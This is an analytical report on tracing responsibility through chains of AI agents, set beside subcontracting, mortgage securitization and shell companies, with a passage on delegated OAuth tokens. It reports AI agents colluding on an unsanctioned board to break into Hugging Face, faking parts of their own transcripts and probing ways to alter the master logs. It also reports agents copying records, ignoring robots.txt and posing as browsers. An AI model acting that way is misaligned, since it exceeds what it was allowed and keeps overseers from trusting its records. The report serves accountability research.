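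More recent work looks at what evidence an investigator needs. Nian and colleagues point to CatchBench, a 2026 benchmark that compares how easily an investigator can detect failures from evidence gathered before, during and after a run. They also show that one missing field can make an audit inconclusive. If payments need approval but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many events it records.

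Their tests of hidden signals in agents' text worked better when the text was intact. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of the text to the right agent. It could also recover the order of the agents' passages in the final output, but not which agents had instructed which. The method helps with a disputed report, but it would not help much with D, whose offence was copying records.

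### Twelve hundred agents and one operator

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested tracing on a far larger scale. The company was running agents on a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them began communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produced with the safety organisation Redwood Research.

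The agents had developed their own delegation chains. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them to others. METR checked the records of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 of those agents had at some point received work that led back to the coordinator. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

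Anyone tracing such a chain back would find that an agent, not a person, had asked for the break-in. OpenAI had started the agents and given them their original tasks, but other agents told them to attack Hugging Face, without the authority to do so. The usual method of finding the originating principal and asking what they authorised therefore does not work well here. It is easier to establish who operated the agents, because OpenAI operated all of them.

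The investigators had records that few others would have. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Three people worked on site for six days over three visits and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They could not read everything, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. The data also lacked a small part of the agents' communication. The investigators initially thought a recurring label referred to a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

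In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully faked part of the record of what they did. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the fakes they saw were tests that were easy to notice, and that the team did not see agents succeed in altering the master copy of the transcripts. But agents had looked for ways to alter it, so an investigator can't assume that a detailed log is accurate.

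The AI reviewers also made mistakes. METR reported in a footnote to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (quoted by a reader on the forum LessWrong) that one reviewing agent failed to make clear that an act by one of the attackers was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewing agent thought the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had obtained approval from the message board, but that approval came from other agents in the same unsanctioned group. METR saw no evidence that either reviewer was deliberately misleading, but an investigation needs to catch mistakes about authority like this one.

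The investigation had a narrow scope. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions. It could also redact non-public information, though METR says the published report notes any redaction important to its conclusions. Greenblatt points out that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that a compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, both of which were outside the investigation's scope.

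Despite its size, this case was easier than the chairs because one company had started every agent, held the transcripts, and could decide to let investigators in. Reconstructing how the customer records were copied would require cooperation from A's provider, the company behind B, C's seller and the firm that rented out D's server, and any of them could refuse.

### Measured losses and argued ones

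The evidence is strongest for the loss of purpose and the loss of limits, because the book-search experiments and the office tasks with reserved actions both compared delegation with a single agent under controlled conditions.

The evidence on identity is thinner. Shapira and colleagues showed that an agent can mistake an impostor for its owner, but their study does not establish how often this happens in ordinary use. METR's investigation shows how much work remains even when one operator hands over most of the records, but it does not measure how much visibility investigators lose with each additional company.

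The claim that contracts fail to reach the far end of a delegation chain and the responsibility vacuum that Romanchuk and Bondar describe are plausible but not yet demonstrated. The experiments on blame measured how it shifts from one person to another across a single handover. None tested whether blame keeps diminishing over several handovers, or diminishes faster when the delegates are AI agents.

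## What do subcontracting, securitization and shell companies teach?

The laboratory games involved only one handover. Garment orders, home loans and anonymous companies have involved much longer chains for decades, and in each field someone eventually tried to hold a distant party responsible for the result.

### Subcontracting and the fissured workplace

A hotel cleaner may work for a cleaning firm that a management company hired to meet the hotel brand's standards. The economist David Weil, who once ran the US Labor Department's wage enforcement division, calls this a "fissured workplace". He uses the term for outsourcing, subcontracting, franchising and platform work, according to The Justice's *Heller School dean testifies at House labor subcommittees* (2019).

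The lead firm still cares about quality and price but leaves pay and conditions to its contractors. Times Higher Education's *The Fissured Workplace*, a review of Weil's book, explains that this limits the lead firm's liability under employment law. It also turns wages into a price on which contractors compete. Weil told PBS that when someone gets hurt, the lead company can argue that it is not responsible because it is not the direct employer. He added that one response to the US safety law of the early 1970s was to move some work outside the organisation. The law, which was meant to make employers answerable, may therefore have lengthened some subcontracting chains.

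Slides by Weil (2016) cite an estimate that 3–6% of covered workers in California and New York experience minimum-wage violations and those affected lose about 40% of their earnings. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of subcontracting from other causes of underpayment. Weil's answer was to direct enforcement at the lead company at the top of the subcontracting chain.

### What the auditors missed at Rana Plaza

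Brands that buy clothes from factories they do not own often rely on social audits, which are inspections of working conditions by outside firms. On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Bangladesh that housed five garment factories, collapsed. The collapse killed 1,135 people and injured more than 2,000, according to Human Rights Watch (2018).

The German company TÜV Rheinland audited one of the factories, Phantom Apparel, a few months before the collapse, according to *More for show than safety* by ECCHR, a European legal campaign group. Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights network, says the auditors missed child labour and described the building as of "good construction quality". It also says that Bureau Veritas overlooked several obvious building violations when it audited another factory there. ECCHR and Clean Clothes Campaign both campaign against the audit industry,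 so theirs is one side's account of who was at fault.

The auditors' instructions explain part of this. The University of Aberdeen's *Social audits and modern slavery* notes that before the collapse, social audits seldom covered a building's structure. TÜV said it had used the tools and procedures of the audit scheme it was working under. That fairly answers the charge that it missed a structural fault, but it doesn't explain why it praised the construction, since an auditor who had not examined the structure had no basis for an opinion on it.

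Buyers did not have to act on dangers they knew about, either. The Aberdeen researchers describe an audit for Walmart that recorded violations of the retailer's code at Tazreen, another Bangladeshi factory. Walmart kept buying from Tazreen until a fire there.

### What the Accord changed

Less than a month after Rana Plaza, brands began to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement with trade unions. According to Labor Notes' *Bangladesh Accord Gets a Lifeline While Workers Organize Wildcat Strikes*, brands had to keep their suppliers while the factories made repairs, workers could refuse dangerous work, and the public could see factory names, inspection results and repair plans. The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty charity, adds that signatories had to pay for repairs and risked lawsuits in their home countries if they broke the agreement.

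The duty to keep suppliers addresses a problem that better auditing would not. If a brand can drop any factory with a bad report, the factory has a reason to hide its defects, and the brand can meet its own standards without making the workers any safer. Under the Accord, a brand that learned of a cracked pillar had to make sure it was repaired.

Anner's *Binding Power* (2018) describes dramatic gains in building safety and credits them largely to obligations that voluntary schemes lack, but it also finds that union growth had stalled. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories* reports that most of the hazards are gone.

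It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from the binding contract. Other brands set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, and an LSE article describes independent inspection and robust enforcement of repair plans under both schemes. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from proper inspections and enforced repairs, whatever the legal form.

The reforms may also have reduced employment. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that Bangladesh had 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017 than it would have had without the disaster and the activism that followed. These figures cover the whole reaction to Rana Plaza, including both schemes.

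Contractual duties also end when the contract does. The Accord's Bangladesh office passed its functions to a local council in June 2020, and the brands' obligations expired on 31 August 2021. More than 175 companies joined a successor agreement in its first year, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, and brands and unions negotiated a new binding agreement for Bangladesh in November 2023.

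### Selling the loan

A bank that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower cannot repay. Securitization separates making a loan from bearing that loss. A broker finds the borrower, a lender makes the loan and sells it, a trust pools it with many others, and investors buy claims on the pool's income. By the time a borrower defaults, the broker and the lender have usually taken their fees. The share of US subprime loans, made mostly to riskier borrowers, that were securitized rose from under 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006.

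*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) tested whether lenders check borrowers less carefully when they expect to sell the loan. It used the fact that investors were wary of borrowers who scored below 620 on FICO, an American credit score. A lender could therefore sell the loan of a borrower who scored 621 more easily than that of a nearly identical borrower who scored 619.

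The theory depends on the difference between hard information, such as a credit score, which passes easily from seller to buyer, and soft information, such as whether the borrower's job looks secure. Soft information takes effort to gather and the investor never sees it, so a lender that plans to sell the loan has little reason to gather it.

The data covered more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, where the borrower supplied little proof of income, Keys and colleagues found more than twice as many securitized loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below. The loans just above 620 defaulted within two years more often, although their higher scores should have made them slightly safer. The difference was 10–25% of the average default rate of 5%, or roughly half a percentage point to one point. The number of fully documented loans jumped similarly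 at a score of 600, but defaults did not differ significantly, presumably because the paperwork already contained most of what a careful lender would want to know.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011) reject this reading. They argue that lenders treated 620 as a dividing line because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant buyers of American mortgages, had written the cutoff into their guidelines on how closely to examine an application. A lender following those guidelines would examine an applicant with a score of 619 more closely than one with a score of 621, whether or not it meant to sell the loan. In Bubb and Kaufman's main sample, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the proportion of loans sold did not.

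Keys and colleagues replied that this sample wrongly mixed loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold to private investors, and that the private market used the 620 rule only for low-documentation loans. They also pointed to New Jersey and Georgia, which passed laws against predatory lending in 2002 and 2003 that made loans harder to securitize. The jumps at 620 shrank while the laws were strictly enforced and quickly returned after repeal, which suggests that the cutoff was tied to selling loans.

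The data Keys and colleagues used had a weakness, because they covered only loans that lenders had sold. The data included twice as many loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it, which could mean that lenders sold a larger share of their loans above 620 or that they made more loans there. Keys and colleagues inferred that lenders sold a larger share, because credit scores are spread smoothly across the population. Bubb and Kaufman dispute this inference.

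Both sides agree that borrowers just above the line got less scrutiny. If Keys and colleagues are right, lenders became careless because they were distant from the eventual loss. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, later buyers had considerable control over lenders through guidelines backed by software, contracts and monitoring. The second explanation would be more encouraging for anyone trying to govern a long chain.

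### A mortgage with no paper trail

Parties to securitizations also lost track of who owned what. On 1 December 2005 Antonio Ibanez of Massachusetts took out a mortgage with Rose Mortgage. Study Buddy Pro's *U.S. Bank National Association v. Ibanez*, a student guide to the case, lists the later holders: Option One, Lehman Brothers Bank, Lehman Brothers Holdings, Structured Asset Securities Corporation and finally U.S. Bank, as trustee for a pool with 1,220 other mortgages.

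Option One had signed its transfer "in blank", without naming the recipient. Like a bearer token, the document could change hands without anyone recording who held it. According to the legal commentary on Mondaq, none of the four transactions after the last recorded transfer assigned the mortgage.

U.S. Bank foreclosed on a house, bought it at the foreclosure sale and asked the courts to confirm that it was the owner. The bank said that a trust agreement had given it the mortgage, but according to Quimbee's *U.S. Bank National Association v. Ibanez*, it never showed the court that agreement and instead produced a memorandum written for investors. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts ruled against the bank in *U.S. Bank Nat. Ass'n v. Ibanez* (2011) because a lender must hold the mortgage before it starts to foreclose.

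The missing paperwork hurt the bank, which was claiming a right and so had to prove every link in the chain. The supplier whose customer records D copied is in the opposite position, because it has to find out who ran D before it can claim anything.

The ruling has limited reach. The law firm Katten points out that in many states a mortgage automatically follows the borrower's promissory note, so a lender there may not need a separate assignment.

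### Claims that travel with the debt

Suppose a salesman sells you a worthless water filter on credit and then sells your loan to a finance company. Under older commercial law, a finance company that bought the loan in good faith was a "holder in due course" and could collect from you whatever the salesman had done. You could still sue the salesman, but only if you could find him. The National Consumer Law Center's *The Holder Rule Is the FTC's Most Effective Tool against Fraud* (2009) describes this as a perfect system for profiting from fraud.

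The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule against it in 1975. Sellers must put a notice in their consumer credit contracts that lets the borrower raise the same claims and defences against any later holder of the contract as against the seller (FTC, *Holder in Due Course Rule*). The notice also caps what the borrower can recover at the amount already paid. If the filter cost 1,000 dollars and you have paid 600, you can refuse to pay the other 400 and claim back up to 600.

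This rule attaches the duty to the debt, so the duty remains however many times the debt changes hands, even if the salesman has left town. It also gives finance companies a reason to find out which salesmen cheat, because the companies will bear part of the loss. The rule covers credit for retail purchases of goods and services, as the FDIC's *FTC Rule* (2024) explains, so it would not have helped Ibanez with a loan for a house.

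### Buying a company that nobody can trace

A shell company has a legal identity but little else. It can hold a bank account, own property and sign contracts. Most shells serve lawful purposes, but police have a problem when they cannot find the beneficial owner, the person who really controls the company. International rules therefore require countries to make sure the authorities can identify that person. In practice, the duty often falls on corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients.

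In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers obey the international rules on identifying customers. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they emailed 3,773 providers in 182 countries a total of 7,466 times, asking what a company would cost and what identity documents they would need. They assigned different versions of the email at random. In the basic version, the sender lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. In others, the sender worked in government procurement in a highly corrupt country or for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia. Some senders cited the international rules or possible penalties, and in one version the sender offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

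Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. The researchers also worked out how many providers a customer would have to approach, on average, to get an offer without showing any documents:

| Where the provider was based | Approaches needed |
|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 |
| Developing countries | 12 |
| Rich countries | 7.8 |

Despite their reputation, tax havens complied best with the rule that shell company providers must verify their customers' identities. Findley and colleagues argue that rich countries are unwilling rather than unable to enforce the rule, since poorer countries manage it. Some places that license and inspect their providers had near-perfect records. In a separate sample of 1,722 US providers, only ten asked for the notarised documents that the rule requires.

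Many providers never replied, which could have been a polite way of turning away suspicious customers. To check, the researchers sent those providers a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% did not reply to that message either.

Telling providers about the rules made no significant difference, but mentioning the US tax authority, the IRS, significantly reduced offers without identification, from 11.1% to 7.6% of enquiries in the US sample. Offering extra money had a more mixed effect than the report's summary suggests. Requests for notarised documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2% of enquiries, but offers with no documents did not rise.

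*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020–21. Offers that required no identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of enquiries, or from about 22% to 26% among providers that replied. Because the two groups of providers differed, this is weak evidence that things got worse, but fairly good evidence that a decade of new rules had not made them much better.

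### Ownership registers in 2026

The main reform of that decade was the ownership register, a government list of who controls each company. The British register listed an owner called Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Findley and colleagues point out that it and the other registers they looked at did not verify what people declared.

The European Union required member states to set up registers of companies' real owners in 2015 and to open them to the public in 2018. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access because it breached rights to privacy and data protection. At least eight countries immediately suspended access, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). The organisation says journalists and campaigners often still struggle to find out who owns a company, even in countries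 that kept their registers open.

A 2024 directive replaced public access with access for people who can show a legitimate interest, and it presumes that journalists, campaign groups and academics working on money laundering have one. Countries had until 10 July 2026 to adopt the detailed rules. In September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 countries that had not reported doing so. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) found that by 25 November only Austria had moved to a working system since the notices. Some of the others, including France and Luxembourg, already offered some form of access.

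The United States has moved further away from ownership transparency. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 created a central database of company owners for law enforcement. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule that exempts US companies and US persons from reporting. The Treasury also said it would delete the reports they had already filed. Foreign companies registered in the US must still report their foreign owners. The Act remains law, and the law firm Butler Snow thinks the exemption may not settle the matter.

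### How far the comparison with agents goes

| | Garment orders | Securitized loans | Shell companies | Agent chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What passes along | Work | The right to payment | Use of a legal identity | Tasks and permissions |
| Who is hard to see | The workers, from the brand | The borrower, from the investor | The owner, from the police | Later agents, from the principal |
| Why people don't look | A certificate is cheaper than a repair | The seller has its fee before any default | Asking questions loses customers | The result arrives whether or not anyone checks |
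| Remedy tried | Binding agreement with unions | Claims follow the loan | Identity checks and registers | Mostly proposals |
| What happened | Safer buildings, possibly fewer jobs | Borrowers can resist whoever collects | Little improvement by 2020–21 | Little evidence yet |

Delegation between AI agents resembles these cases most closely in its incentives. Brands, loan buyers and company sellers could all have learned more than they did, but knowing more would have cost them money or made it harder to deny responsibility. A's provider is in much the same position. It earns nothing by asking whether B has subcontracted the search for chairs, and if it learned about D, the supplier could reasonably ask why the provider had done nothing. An agent that accepts a report marked "complete" without asking how the work was done is relying on hard information, as the investors did.

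The remedies that worked best put the duty on someone with money and a fixed address. The brands were easier to sue than a factory owner in Dhaka, and a finance company is easier to find than a travelling salesman. The identity rule for shell companies relied on thousands of small sellers, and it worked where governments licensed and inspected them. These cases give some support to making an agent's operator accept liability for everything downstream, but they help less when nobody can identify the operator.

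AI agents can do harm much faster than the companies in these cases. The Accord's inspectors had time to find dangerous buildings and get them repaired, and Ibanez's mortgage took months to reach the trust. D could copy the customer records within minutes of the owner's request, before anyone had read a status report. Compensation still makes sense as a remedy, since the supplier can claim its losses later, but remedies that depend on an inspector arriving in time would need a technical substitute for the inspector.

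Agents are also easier to create in large numbers than shell companies. Setting up a shell company takes a few hours or days and costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, but each one requires a government filing. An agent can start a sub-agent without filing anything, so a register of individual agents would probably go out of date even faster than a register of companies.

In the shell-company experiment, a mention of the IRS made some American providers more careful, apparently because they feared personal consequences. Reid and colleagues observed that liability does not deter AI agents in this way. This difference matters less for the Accord and the FTC's rule, which made companies pay and did not rely on frightening whoever did the work at the end of the chain.

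Software can record handovers between agents far more fully than the lenders recorded the transfers of Ibanez's mortgage, if each operator keeps the records. But an operator can choose not to, like the company provider that told the shell-company researchers "no information is taken, so none can be given". In Massachusetts, a bank that made that choice would have lost the house. An operator without logs currently has less to lose, unless a court or a contract holds it responsible for the missing records.

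## What changes when the chain crosses operators, borders and self-hosted models?

Whether a court or a contract can hold anyone responsible for missing records depends largely on who runs the agent, and in which country.

### Who has the logs and the off switch?

| | Sub-agents in one company | Two companies under contract | Strangers met through a marketplace | Self-hosted model, operator unknown |
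|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs | The company | Each company, for its own agents | Each seller; the marketplace has account and payment records | The operator, if it keeps any; the host has rental records |
| Who can suspend the agent | The company | The agent's operator; the client can only withdraw work and access | The seller; the marketplace can close the account | The operator; the host can shut down the server |
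| Who can compel disclosure | Management; courts and regulators | The other company; courts and regulators | The marketplace; courts where it or the seller is based | Courts where the host is based, for what the host holds |
| On what basis | Ownership; procedural and data protection law | Audit clauses; procedural and data protection law | Terms of service; procedural law | Procedural or criminal law |

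Even when one company runs every agent, its records may be poor. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a service. Two agents with the same key look identical in a log. Switching off a single agent can also be difficult. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

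A client can inspect the other company's logs only if it negotiated that right in the contract. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data for a client must also accept audits and get the client's authorisation before bringing in a subcontractor, and it remains liable to the client if the subcontractor fails. These rules would have covered B's hiring of C if A's provider had sent B personal data to process. They don't help the supplier in the same way, because nobody in the chain was processing customer records on the supplier's behalf.

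In a marketplace, the company behind B may never learn the name of C's seller. The EU's Digital Services Act requires larger online marketplaces to collect traders' names, addresses and identity documents, but only where consumers can buy from those traders. The rule would not cover a marketplace that sells agents only to businesses.

Records are weakest when people host the models themselves. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI* that self-hosted agents may process regulated data without logging it.

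### Why identity systems stop at the company's edge

Inside a company, one authorisation server can issue every token, and every service can trust it. But if D presents a token to the supplier, the supplier's system has to evaluate a credential from an issuer it may have no record of. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) describes this problem for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is one consultant's draft, not an adopted standard, and it deliberately proposes no solution.

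Registering agents in advance is the traditional answer. Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents*, a draft by staff of Cisco, Amazon's cloud business and two other firms, describe a manufacturer whose agent checks stock at many suppliers and would have to register separately with each one. Software can automate this, but registration doesn't prove what the manufacturer allowed its agent to do. The number of registrations also grows quickly, since 50 agents and 200 suppliers would need 10,000. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, adds that operators start agents on demand, so an agent may not exist early enough to register.

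Companies could instead agree to trust each other's authorisation servers, but covering every pair among 1,000 companies would take 499,500 agreements. A common issuer would reduce that to 1,000, but competitors in different countries would have to accept its rules and its power to exclude them. Reece treats two companies with no agreement covering the request as the general case.

The supplier could also contact the company that issued the credential every time an agent used it. Reece objects that this slows each request and makes it fail when the issuer's server is down. It also lets the issuer see where and when its agents are working. According to Reece, no widely deployed system lets a company check another organisation's whole delegation chain without such a call and also supports revocation and a joint audit.

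A company can publish the key that verifies its signatures, and software can fetch it automatically, but a supplier dealing with that company for the first time also has to know that the key belongs to the real company and not to someone using its name. Reece argues that no technical mechanism can remove this uncertainty at first contact. Once two companies have established the link, they can preserve it when keys change, so regular partners face the problem only once. When a marketplace agent is hired for a single task, the work of establishing that link is unlikely to be reused.

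Experiments can easily leave out the problem of deciding whose keys to trust. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), four agents representing a client, a patient, a hospital and an insurer handled an invented medical claim. The participants knew the path in advance and already had one another's keys. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes records that let an investigator verify a chain across companies without a shared authority or public log. Someone must still vet the operators on the list of trusted keys, because if attackers can add themselves, the investigator can't tell them from legitimate operators.

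A genuine credential may also mean something different abroad. Diaconu and colleagues describe a European financial agent that presents proof of GDPR compliance to an American institution, which still has to decide whether that proof satisfies its own rules.

### Suppliers who hide their suppliers

Any shared identity system also has to work even though B's company is reluctant to reveal C. Diaconu and colleagues propose credentials that reveal only selected details. Their proposal relates to the wider question of how to pass authority down a chain.

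One argument for secrecy is that the supplier doesn't need to know the name of everyone in the chain. On a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, morrow quotes Alan Karp's suggestion that each delegator use an identifier that means nothing to outsiders. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A could hold B responsible and B could hold C responsible without anyone having to publish the whole chain.

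In another message (2026), morrow objects to showing only proof that an agent had authorisation, because the recipient can't tell from it which data protection authority has jurisdiction, or whether the principal kept the power to halt the agent or handed it over. Karp's approach also fails if C's seller disappears, as a chain of contracts does.

A hub could hold the full record while keeping the parties' terms confidential. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) found that when competing parties aren't allowed to see one another's terms, a shared record splits into two-party threads and one hub that holds them all. In the chairs example, the marketplace might be that hub, but it would need to know about D, which C started outside any sale.

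### Asking for the logs in four countries

Suppose the supplier and A's provider are in Portugal, like the shop owner. B's company is German, the marketplace that lists C is American, and D's server is in a country that hasn't joined any treaty on sharing evidence. The supplier can start by asking each company for its logs. They may all refuse, sometimes for good reason, because the logs contain other customers' data.

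A Portuguese court can order A's provider to produce its records, which should name B's company. It can ask a German court for B's records under the EU's 2020 regulation on taking evidence, and the German court must act within 90 days. The evidence must be for a case that someone has started or plans to start.

If B's records lead to the American marketplace, the supplier can use section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, which lets someone with an interest in a foreign case ask a US federal court to order a local person or company to hand over evidence. The judge can refuse. Another US law, the Stored Communications Act, generally stops companies that store the public's messages from disclosing the contents in a civil case. They may still disclose who the customer is, so the supplier could get the seller's account details without the seller's messages.

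Evidence on D's server is the hardest to obtain. The Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 lets courts in member countries ask one another for evidence, and it requires prompt handling but sets no deadline. A country outside the convention has no duty under it to reply, and a Portuguese order has no force there on its own. The supplier might have more success if the hosting company has an office or assets in the EU.

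These steps mostly have to happen in order because each answer identifies the next company to ask. If each of the first three steps took three months, the supplier would reach D's host nine months after the copying. A host that deletes its records after 90 days would no longer have any from that time.

Criminal investigators can get data across borders faster. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, lets judicial authorities send orders directly to service providers in other member states. Providers have ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency, and authorities can also order them to preserve data for 60 days. The regulation covers providers from outside the EU if they offer services there. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must disclose data they control to US investigators who have the right legal order, even if the data is stored abroad.

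The supplier can't issue these orders itself. It would have to persuade the authorities to investigate a crime, which may be difficult if nobody in the chain clearly asked for customer records. Even if they investigate, they can't obtain logs that nobody kept.

### When the model runs on someone's own machine

A company that offers its model as an online service can watch for abuse and close an account. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this once someone has downloaded it. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, compares model weights to software files that people can copy, alter and retrain without the developer seeing the result. A licence can still prohibit certain uses, but to enforce it the developer has to discover the breach and find whoever committed it. *Silent Brothers* identified at least 201 machines using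 standard instructions that told models to ignore safety limits.

Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that were open to the public internet and running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. About 48% had models listed as able to call tools, though this doesn't show that anyone was using them as agents. A core of about 23,000 machines produced most of the activity.

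SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16–19% of the machines, depending on the method, and it describes nearly a fifth as anonymous. That figure doesn't directly measure how many operators are untraceable, because an operator may be hard to find even on a known network, and a hosting provider might know its customer on a network the researchers couldn't classify.

The best-known self-hosted agent software of 2026 is OpenClaw, which people can install on their own computers and connect to their files, email and other accounts. Counts of OpenClaw agents exposed to the internet vary widely. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found 21,639 on 31 January. Less than two weeks later, the security company SecurityScorecard counted more than 135,000, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). For late March,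 longform.social (2026) gives a Censys count of 63,070, while *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000.

The scanners used different methods and missed agents they couldn't reach, so none of their counts gives the total in use. Interest may also have peaked. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that monthly additions to OpenClaw's public registry of skills, the instructions that extend what an agent can do, had fallen from their spring high.

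Many of these agents are easier to cut off than D, which has its model on the server and needs no API key to use it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw agents as needing API keys to use a language model. If the key is for a commercial model, the provider can revoke it even though the agent runs on the user's own computer.

### Hosts, payment firms and websites

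Even D runs on a rented server, so its host can probably stop it and may know who paid the rent. The name could be false, though, and the shell-company experiment gives little reason to expect every seller to check. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that exposed OpenClaw agents were also heavily concentrated at major cloud and hosting providers, which can shut down a customer's machine. Of the Ollama machines SentinelLABS found, 32% were at the largest cloud companies, but another 32% were on telecom and home networks, where security teams often can't shut a machine down.

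Payment firms could help find C's seller, because B paid for the work. They would be less useful for D, because C started it without a separate sale. Some designs also avoid the usual payment firms. In *NostrAgent* (2026), agents buy data over Lightning, a network for Bitcoin payments. The design charges for each identity to make fake ones expensive, but a payment can do that without showing who made it.

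A website can refuse agents that don't identify themselves only if it can recognise them as agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that only 7 of its 30 agents published stable identifiers and network addresses that websites could check, while 6 imitated ordinary Chrome browsers. For 21, it found no documentation that they disclosed by default that they were AI. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that voluntary signing doesn't help a website deal with agents that choose not to sign.

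Results from actual traffic are worse. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) says that 80% of AI agents don't identify themselves properly and 80% of websites don't check. DataDome sells bot protection, so it has an interest in high figures. But it also sent requests under false agent names to about 700,000 of the world's most visited websites, and most granted full access. Any such percentage is uncertain because, as Fortune (2026) notes, detection systems can count only traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern.

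Agents may also ignore a refusal. Digiday (2026) reports figures from the company TollBit showing that 30% of the visits AI bots made to collect content in late 2025 bypassed explicit instructions in robots.txt, a file that tells bots which pages to avoid but cannot block them.

A login requirement and a limit on downloads would protect the supplier's customer records better, because they apply to every visitor, whether or not the supplier can tell it is an agent. They cannot help once someone has stolen a valid login, and the supplier must pay for them even though it hired none of these agents.

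## How can identity and authority be carried down a chain?

Suppose the supplier in the chairs example does require a login. It runs a trade portal where shops look up wholesale prices and place orders, and the shop owner has an account there. The supplier has set the permissions carelessly, so any account that can see prices can also open the customer records. The credential D presents determines whether it can copy those records and how much the supplier can find out afterwards.

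### Acting under the owner's name

The simplest arrangement is for the owner to sign in once and each agent to pass her token to the next, so every request reaches the portal as hers. Engineers call this impersonation, even when no one intends to deceive. The portal's log records only the shop owner, not A, B, C or D, as having read 300 price pages and copied the customer records at two in the morning.

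Apart from the problem with the log, D can do everything the owner's token allows, because the token has the same scope whoever holds it. The supplier can't block D without also locking out the owner, who is a paying customer. She may find it hard to prove that she was asleep.

Identity engineers use "delegation" narrowly to mean acting with an "on-behalf-of" credential that names both user and agent. They contrast it with impersonation, in which the agent appears to be the user. A portal that receives an on-behalf-of credential can set rules for the pair. It might let a user change her delivery address but refuse the same request from any agent acting for her.

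*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) lists three things a service should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the permissions it is using. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had a doctor's abilities and gives it a file that includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the rest of the file and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had described the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

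### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth already has a way to put both names in one token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it in January 2020 as RFC 8693, the standard for token exchange. In the chairs example it could work like this:

1. The owner signs in at an authorisation server that the supplier trusts and approves A. The server issues A a token with the owner as its subject.
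2. A gives the search to B. B sends the server two tokens, the one it got from A, which represents the owner, and another that proves B's own identity.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether its policy lets B act for the owner. If so, it issues a new token with the owner as subject, B as the current actor and A as an earlier one.
4. C repeats the procedure with the token it gets from B.

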